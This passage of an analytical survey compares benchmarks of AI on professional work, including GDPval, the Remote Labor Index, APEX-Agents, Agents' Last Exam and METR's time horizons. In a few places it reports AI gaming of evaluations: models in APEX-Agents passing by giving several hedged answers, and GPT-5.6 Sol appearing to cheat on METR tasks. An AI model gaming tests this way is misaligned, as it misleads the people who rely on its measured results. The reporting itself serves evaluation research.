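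Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to build a benchmark around GDP shares or O*NET, as GDPval does, because they expect AI revenue to come first from a few fields where very capable models are worth a lot. Their own test covers 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Their choice of fields makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's broader selection is more useful for learning about ordinary office work.

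### How professionals built the tasks

OpenAI recruited people with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and an average of 14. About one applicant in ten passed the screening, which included a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These requirements were much stricter than the six months of experience the MIT researchers required. Pay was at least $40 an hour.

The professionals wrote tasks based on their past work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work. OpenAI's models flagged problems in the drafts, such as a task that looked like it would take only five minutes. Other professionals then reviewed each task at least three times, and five on average. One of them had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the material provided.

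The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade the models on those tasks. They estimate that the tasks take a professional seven hours on average. A few very long tasks raise that average. The median for the public set is five hours, and the longest task takes 100.

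GDPval covers fewer kinds of work than the MIT study but in more detail. Its public tasks correspond to 208 O*NET tasks, about 14% of those listed for the 44 occupations, while the MIT raters covered more than 6,000. An MIT task instance is a description of about 150 words, whereas a GDPval request can come with dozens of files.

### One task, from brief to comparison

In one of the public tasks, the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. New and prospective members can stay at the club while they buy or build a home there, and the concierges manage the reservations for these stays. They need a written procedure so that everyone enters the reservations the same way.

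The request is for a PDF that is easy to follow, carries professional branding and works in print and on screen. It comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps for making a reservation and the other containing screenshots. The documents show how the reservation system works, so the model only has to read them, match the screenshots to the steps, lay out the pages and export the result.

A professional makes the same document. A grader who knows the occupation gets the request, the reference files and the two PDFs, without being told who made which. She might notice that one version skips a step, or that its screenshots are too small to read. She chooses the better version or calls it a tie, and writes down her reasons. A comparison takes more than an hour on average.

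For the main results, the researchers collected three deliverables from each model for every task and had three graders compare each one with the professional's. Each model therefore had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons in which the grader considered the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

The researchers admit that graders could sometimes guess which version came from AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. We don't know whether graders who recognised a model were harsher or kinder to it.

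### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share of wins or ties, at 47.6%. OpenAI's own GPT-5 had 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Patwardhan and colleagues first described Claude's result as just over half of the tasks, but corrected this to just under half in the version for ICLR, a machine learning conference.

These scores are now only of historical interest. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The team's 2026 ICLR poster, also titled *GDPval*, puts the top model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave still higher scores:

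| Model | Scores published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Small differences between these scores probably don't mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI recommends for harder questions, got 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

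The April figures seem to be the newest official ones. OpenAI left win-or-tie rates out of the score tables for its next two major releases, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) in July and *GPT-6 Astra* in September, possibly because a model that already beats or matches the professional in most comparisons has little room to improve. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this lack of room and suggested replacing the professionals' work in the comparisons with work from increasingly strong models.

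The researchers treat 50% as parity with professionals, which is slightly too low because ties count in the model's favour. If graders compared the work of two equally good professionals and called 20% of the pairs ties, each professional would win 40% of the time and win or tie 60% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard has separate figures for wins alone and for wins plus ties. The distinction hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which lost only 15% of its comparisons and so won more often than it lost, unless about 70% or more were ties.

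### Why the models lost

Graders had to explain their choices, so the researchers could use a model to sort the explanations by type of failure. They did this for one model from each of the four developers in the first round. These are some of the results, as a share of all the work each model produced:

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
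| Requested file missing | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Required content missing | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Wrong file format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Factual errors were fairly rare. Failures to follow the instructions were more common, especially for Gemini and Grok, which often didn't provide a promised file.

The table leaves most of the losses unexplained, however. Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, but its failures add up to only about 15%, even with two smaller categories included. In many of the other cases, the grader may simply have preferred the professional's version.

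A follow-up supports this. The researchers took a sample of GPT-5's losses and had other experts rate how bad the work was. Roughly half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work but the professional's version was better. About 29% were for unusable work, including about 3% for "catastrophic" work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version, which is about as often as GDPval's graders disagree in general.

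GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If this sample is typical, 29% of those losses, or about 18% of all its deliverables, were unfit for use. Roughly four fifths may therefore have been usable, twice its win-or-tie rate. This is a rough estimate, because nobody checked the winning deliverables for serious flaws in the same way. Still, AI's measured success depends heavily on whether its work has to be acceptable or has to match an experienced professional's.

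The 3% implies a catastrophic result in about one of every 50 deliverables. In medicine or law, a single such result could outweigh what the AI saves on the other 49.

### File formats and layout

Claude's lead over GPT-5 came from tasks that required formatted files. The Decoder reports that Claude's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint presentations, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files. GPT-5 scored 36% for Excel files but did better than Claude on plain text, where all the models had low scores.

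The Decoder suggests that graders may prefer work with good layout and visual design even when its content is no better. That seems likely, although layout is sometimes part of the job. The golf club asked for a document that was easy to follow and professionally branded, so a grader who prefers the better-looking PDF is following the brief. Attractive formatting would be a worse reason to prefer an Excel model that someone will use to make a budget decision.

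The comparison between formats has two other weaknesses. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than tasks with files, so the format may not explain the difference in difficulty. They also ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to include its new feature for creating files, while OpenAI's models worked with web search and a tool for running code. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from the app.

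### More reasoning, better instructions and less context

Many of GPT-5's formatting problems were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers gave GPT-5 new instructions to convert every page or slide to an image, check the image and correct any problems before handing in the work. They also had it make four versions of each deliverable and used another copy of GPT-5 to choose the best.

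The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5 looked at its own work in 97% of cases, up from 15% before the change. But its win rate rose by only five percentage points, which still left it well behind the professionals.

Letting the models reason for longer had a similar effect. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised scores by up to 4.3 points for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 6.1 points for GPT-5.

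In another experiment, the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. For the golf club, a shortened request might ask for a reservation procedure without saying who will read it or what the screenshots are for. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Real requests often leave out such details, which is a reason to expect lower scores at work than in GDPval, at least for models of GPT-5's generation.

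### Time and cost after someone checks the work

When GDPval came out, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That figure compares how long models and professionals take to produce a deliverable. It leaves out the time to check the AI's work and redo it when it isn't good enough.

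Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the savings with these steps included. On the public tasks, a professional needs 404 minutes on average, and a grader needed 109 minutes to review the work. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, so it took about 4.5 minutes. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if GPT-5's version is worse than a professional's. With a 39% chance of success, the expected time is

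4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without AI. If she instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough, she needs (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster. The weaker models save less time, or none at all:

| Model | Success rate | Speed without review | One try, with review | Repeated tries, with review |
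|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A number below 1 means that using the model takes longer than not using it. GPT-4o responded fastest but was the only model with a number below 1. GPT-5's work is 474 times cheaper before review, but the saving shrinks to 1.18 times with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

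The calculation for repeated tries is probably too optimistic, because it gives every new version the same 39% chance. Some tasks will be too hard for the model, and the professional could reject version after version without getting closer. But Patwardhan and colleagues argue that she would improve her instructions after each failure and review the next version faster. Both effects are plausible, and the data don't show which is larger.

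The estimated savings from trying the AI once may be too low. The estimate assumes that the professional redoes all work that loses to a human's version, but about half of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable. She might also need less than the assumed 109 minutes for review, because graders first have to learn about an unfamiliar request. However, the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the savings.

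With a better model, review takes up most of the remaining time. If GPT-5.5 took as long as GPT-5 and succeeded 84.9% of the time, one try would take about 175 minutes on average, 2.3 times faster than working without AI. Even with a model that always succeeded, the work would be only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking it. To save much more time, people would have to check faster or trust the model enough to check less.

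### GDPval-AA compares models with each other

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's tasks in a separate test, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The models work as agents, so they can take many steps, run commands on a computer and browse the web before handing in their work. Blind comparisons then match one model's work against another's, and the ranking doesn't include any work by human professionals.

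In one task, the audio technician of a touring band needs a one-page stage plan to send to each venue. The plan must show the amplifiers, microphones and monitors (the speakers that let musicians hear themselves) for five band members, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The model can search for icons online, draw the plan, look at the result and move things that overlap. It also has to get details right, such as including both a microphone and a monitor for the drummer, who sings but doesn't use an earpiece.

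Artificial Analysis turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, using a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. In late November 2026, the leaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Each rating had a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three were effectively tied. None of the top 15 entries was an OpenAI model.

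On the usual Elo scale, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 266 points higher, so the formula predicts that graders would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 10 points, so the predicted rate there is 51%.

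An Elo rating can't be converted into a share of tasks done, because only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating wouldn't change the predictions of how often one model beats another. The top model could get the same rating for excellent work on every task as for poor work that was slightly better than the other models'. If Artificial Analysis included the professionals' deliverables in the comparisons, the ratings would also show how often each model beats a human.

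For example, in June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1890 and GPT-5.5 a rating of 1769. In July, OpenAI listed the same models at about 1600 and 1494 on the second version of the test. The change of scale lowered both ratings by more than 270 points, but the gap between them only narrowed from 121 points to 106. Claude's predicted chance of beating GPT-5.5 went from 67% to 65%.

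### Limits of the comparison

The graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified, about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. But the requests are complete, as in the MIT study, and the model gets one attempt, with no feedback and no chance to ask the client for clarification. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on communication between people, proprietary software or knowledge that exists only in someone's head.

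Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, shows that a request can seem complete but leave out an important problem. In one case, a client, Anna, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. Anna hadn't asked about this, but a good accountant would probably have warned her. In the test's 50 cases, instructions are incomplete and records conflict, so the agents have to find such problems themselves.

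OpenAI, which sells some of the models ranked in GDPval, chose the occupations, hired the graders and published the scores. It had an opportunity to favour its own models, but the first results don't suggest that it did, since a competitor's model came top. OpenAI also published the 220 tasks so others can run them, as Artificial Analysis has done.

Now that the tasks are public, developers can train their models on them, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI still has 1,100 unpublished tasks. If it had experts grade new models on those as well, much higher scores on the public tasks would suggest that the models had learned those tasks in particular.

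Other companies have built similar tests. In Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, agents get architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and produce the documents a professional would. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, has a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks. In Artificial Analysis's version of it, three judges grade the work against a list of criteria, and a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a significant made-up claim. GDPval has no such rule, so a well-made document with an invented figure can win if the grader doesn't notice the figure or likes the professional's version even less.

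## Tests on whole freelance projects and long professional assignments

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, uses longer assignments than GDPval. Most are complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, such as animated videos, product designs and architectural drawings. An AI agent has to hand in the finished files. At first, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects, and the best score since then is 15.8%.

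### Buying projects from freelancers

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They considered using O*NET but found it better suited to long-term occupations than to one-off remote jobs. They dropped 21 categories that would be hard to test, such as local photography, which is physical work, and search engine optimisation, where results take too long to appear.

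For the other 43 categories, the researchers advertised on Upwork and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. They paid about $41 for each sample of past work. They also got permission to use a few dozen projects found elsewhere online. After several rounds of checks, they had 240 projects in 23 of the Upwork categories.

Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's own deliverable. The professionals also reported how long they had worked and what the project cost:

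| | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working time | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Price | $632.60 | $200 |

A few very large projects, including some that took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000, raise the mean time and price. Overall, the projects are long but not unusually well paid. Dividing the mean price by the mean time gives about $22 an hour, less than the $29 median wage in the MIT study's April sample.

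### Would a client accept it?

Three people grade each project. Each reads the brief, opens the input files and compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's. The AI's version passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

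Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

Unlike GDPval's graders, those for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the professional's, which could affect their verdicts. They also work much faster, taking 11.4 minutes on average. That is plenty of time to reject an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, but it may be too short to judge good work fairly. The researchers audited every AI deliverable that the graders accepted, but this check would not catch work that was wrongly rejected.

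The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they graded reliably, because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

Only ten of the projects are public, which limits the risk that developers train on the test but also means outsiders can't check how well the graders did. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

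### From six projects to about 38

The newer scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the budgets for the first round from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard:

| Agent | Scores published | Maximum budget per project | Automation rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | $30 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | $30 | 1.7% |
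| Manus | October 2025 | $30 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | $50 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $150 | 15.8% |

Of the 240 projects, 2.5% is six and 15.8% is about 38, so the differences between the 2025 agents are tiny. Manus, a general-purpose agent from a start-up, beat GPT-5 by two projects.

Manus also did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones. Its six successes were worth $1,720, an average of $287, which is less than half the mean project price. In the first round, the agents succeeded mainly at audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts. Graders described 46% of all deliverables as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. The success rate doesn't fall as the professionals' working time goes up, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

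The center first gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, based on 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model before the graders could evaluate the rest. Its score is now 15.8%, still the highest on the leaderboard. The leaderboard lists no newer models, so we don't know how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

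### How much of the rise comes from the set-up?

The July 2026 agents had a much better setup than the 2025 agents. The Center for AI Safety ran each model inside its developer's own coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, and added a tool for operating graphical software with a mouse and keyboard. Each agent had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. It could work on a project for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor.

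The center also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The center found that the critic improves the results but hasn't published by how much.

Some of the rise since 2025 therefore probably comes from the set-up. Measuring how much would require running the older models under the new conditions. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 is more informative, because both had the same software, time limit and critic, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly to offset its higher price per unit of text.

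These budgets are large compared with what freelancers charge. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each accepted deliverable would cost

150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

which is about 50% more than the mean price of a project. The real cost is lower, since the center chose budgets that most attempts wouldn't use up. But a client would also have to spend time working out which deliverables were good enough, and about five in six weren't.

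### Why a good-looking ring fails

In one project, a client wants a new version of her engagement ring. The original has a rectangular, emerald-cut stone, and she wants a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The agent gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and must produce an updated 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring is much better than the ones from earlier models, and in a small picture it could pass for professional work. But its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, have a simple rounded shape that the Center for AI Safety calls low-effort. A jeweller would probably have to redesign them before making the ring, so the client couldn't use the model she paid for as delivered.

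Another client wants to redesign a bathroom. The agent gets a scan of an official floor plan, photos of the site and measurements, and has to produce a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The client might like the picture, but the 3D model would not give her an equally good view of the room from another angle.

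A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. People still do all the official grading, partly because an AI grader the center tried was far too lenient with the newest models.

### Searching through a company's files

Freelancers usually get a brief and the files that go with it, but office workers often have to search through old emails and spreadsheets to find out what a task requires. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to create tests and training data for AI developers, built a benchmark around this problem.

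For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers spend five to ten days on made-up client projects. One person played the client and the others worked as partners, analysts or associates, sending messages and producing documents. The result was 33 collections of files, averaging 166 files each.

The professionals then wrote 480 tasks based on these files. In one, a banker asks for a company's price-earnings ratio, which is easy to calculate once the agent has found the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of annual accounts.

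The professionals estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, in an average of 1.37 hours. The estimates for those 96 tasks averaged 1.70 hours, about a quarter too high. The MIT raters' estimates of task duration could have similar errors.

An AI model grades the answers against a checklist that the professionals wrote, with about four items per task. An agent passes a task only if its answer meets every item. The AI grader agreed with human experts on 98.5% of a sample of 747 judgments. The best agent in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. When it tried each task eight times, it passed at least once on 36.7% of the tasks but every time on only 13.4%.

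Mercor later found that some models were passing by giving several answers when only one was correct, because the checklists rewarded a right answer even if it came with two wrong ones. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised test with 240 tasks that gives these hedged answers no credit. The revision also adds missing information to the files so that every task has one correct answer.

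Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since reported a score of 82.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original 24.0%, because the clearer tasks raised scores overall. Developers may also have trained their models on similar work. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the company sells more than 50,000 tasks built by the same network of experts.

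### Work that a script can check

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, covers far more fields and hardly uses human or AI graders. The team asked more than 250 professionals to contribute projects they had already completed, which had often taken days or weeks. It used O*NET and the government's related classification of occupations to define 55 fields of digital work.

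A script compares most deliverables with a correct version that the agent can't see. In a typical manufacturing task, the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. The script gives the agent zero if the tool would crash into anything. Otherwise, it measures how closely the finished part would match the design. An agent passes a task only if it gets full credit.

Grading with scripts costs little and is consistent, but it rules out open-ended work. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no correct version to compare the result with, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can check the maps and characters. Much professional work is closer to the open-ended request.

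In June 2026, the best agent on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* was GPT-5.5 in Codex, which passed 24.0% of the tasks but none of the hardest ones. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised version, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks. It scored 45.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 38.2% on the older version, so some of the increase since June comes from the revision.

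Many of the failures are partial. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score is 77.4%, so it earned about 58% of the available points on the tasks it failed. How useful partly correct work is depends on the task. Someone can add a missing chart to a report fairly quickly, but a circuit board with one wrong connection may not work at all.

Sun and colleagues also looked at why an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed. In about three quarters of its failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. It often wrote its own short programs instead of using the specialist software professionals use. Better computer skills alone wouldn't fix this, because the agent also has to know how people in the field do the work.

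### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI tests AI more directly, by giving it the work of Epoch's own staff. The 11 tasks include designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The agents have to gather some of the context themselves, and Epoch judges their work by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, scoring an average of 65% on Epoch's grading criteria.

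A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two newer ones, on eleven tasks from one research organisation. None met the standard for an employee. This small sample can't represent the whole economy, and another employer might be less demanding. Still, it is some of the most recent evidence, and it suggests that even the best models of November 2026 fell short on ordinary research work when they had to do all of it.

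### More of the job, but fewer jobs

The MIT study's text-only design excludes most of this work. For the engagement ring, its models could have described a new setting but not built one, and a worker might reasonably have given a good description a 7. The MIT raters also never saw a corrupted file, a video that stops too early or the work of an agent that used last year's accounts. The agent tests include these failures, as well as the many steps an agent takes before handing anything in.

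But these tests leave out most of the occupations in O*NET. APEX-Agents covers only three. Agents' Last Exam is much broader, but its 122 public tasks include only two from law and one from the social sciences, so its score is weak evidence about either field. Sun and colleagues calculate that the Remote Labor Index covers 14 of the 55 fields on their list and GDPval covers 16. The comparison favours their own test because they drew up the list, but it still shows how much digital work the other two leave out.

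None of these tests covers physical work such as cleaning or construction, which the MIT study includes in part. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out tutoring, because it requires contact with a client, and project management, because it requires a team. The status presentation for the steering committee would probably not have qualified for the index.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

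The lack of contact with clients could also make the agents look worse than they are. The owner of the ring might see the first version, ask for better prongs and be happy with the second. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets comments only from another AI, and if that AI misses the flaw in the prongs, the project fails.

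## Does AI success fall as tasks get longer?

In the MIT ratings, AI does only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones. METR's tests of software and research work show a much steeper decline, and METR's time horizon measure depends on that decline. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer.

### How METR finds a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest 30 hours. These are some examples:

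| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster |

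The researchers timed skilled professionals doing most of the tasks. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. The researchers had to estimate the durations of 21 tasks themselves. Overall, these durations are still much better evidence than the MIT raters' estimates.

Each AI model tries every task about eight times, and a program scores the results. The researchers then fit a separate logistic curve for each model. In the notation used earlier, it is

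log-odds of success = b × log₁₀(task duration / time horizon)

When the task duration equals the time horizon, the logarithm is zero and the success rate is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The MIT ratings can't show how consistently a model succeeds on a given instance because no model answered the same instance more than once.

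The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a freelancer's first day on a project than to an experienced employee's normal day.

### Horizons in 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set.

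The horizons of the newest models are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the estimates are uncertain because the test has few very long tasks and the best models can already do most of its tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

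How cheating is scored can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model appeared to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could change every horizon by more than a factor of two in either direction while barely changing the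 growth rate.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth is not exponential. They fit an S-curve to METR's horizons over time and conclude that the curve has already passed its steepest point. (This is a different curve from the one for success against task length.) METR rejects S-curves here because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the ceiling an S-curve predicts. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than double its predecessor's, which is also evidence against an early slowdown, though weak by itself because the intervals are wide.

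In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

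### The same measure in other fields

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, math contests and programming. Their horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in science, math and programming.

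These figures are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume the slope was the same as on its own tasks.

METR also found tests in which length hardly mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take many more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

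Because of cases like this, METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the task length lowers the log-odds of success by less than 0.25 for more than half of the models. In the MIT data, doubling the task length lowers the log-odds by only about 0.08, so by METR's rule the MIT tasks are unsuitable for estimating a time horizon.

Horizons can also be much shorter on real work than on a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that the estimated horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

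### How far apart the slopes are

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope in METR's data and got −1.08, four times as steep as their own −0.27. METR's own figure is steeper still. Its average slope is about −0.6 for each doubling of task length, which is −2.0 for a tenfold increase. For a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, the slopes have these effects:

| Data | Slope | Success on tasks ten times longer |
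|---|---:|---:|
| MIT ratings | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's tasks, estimate by Mertens and colleagues | −1.08 | 34% |
| METR's tasks, METR's average | −2.0 | 17% |

The success rate falls by less than 7 percentage points in the first case, 26 in the second and 43 in the third.

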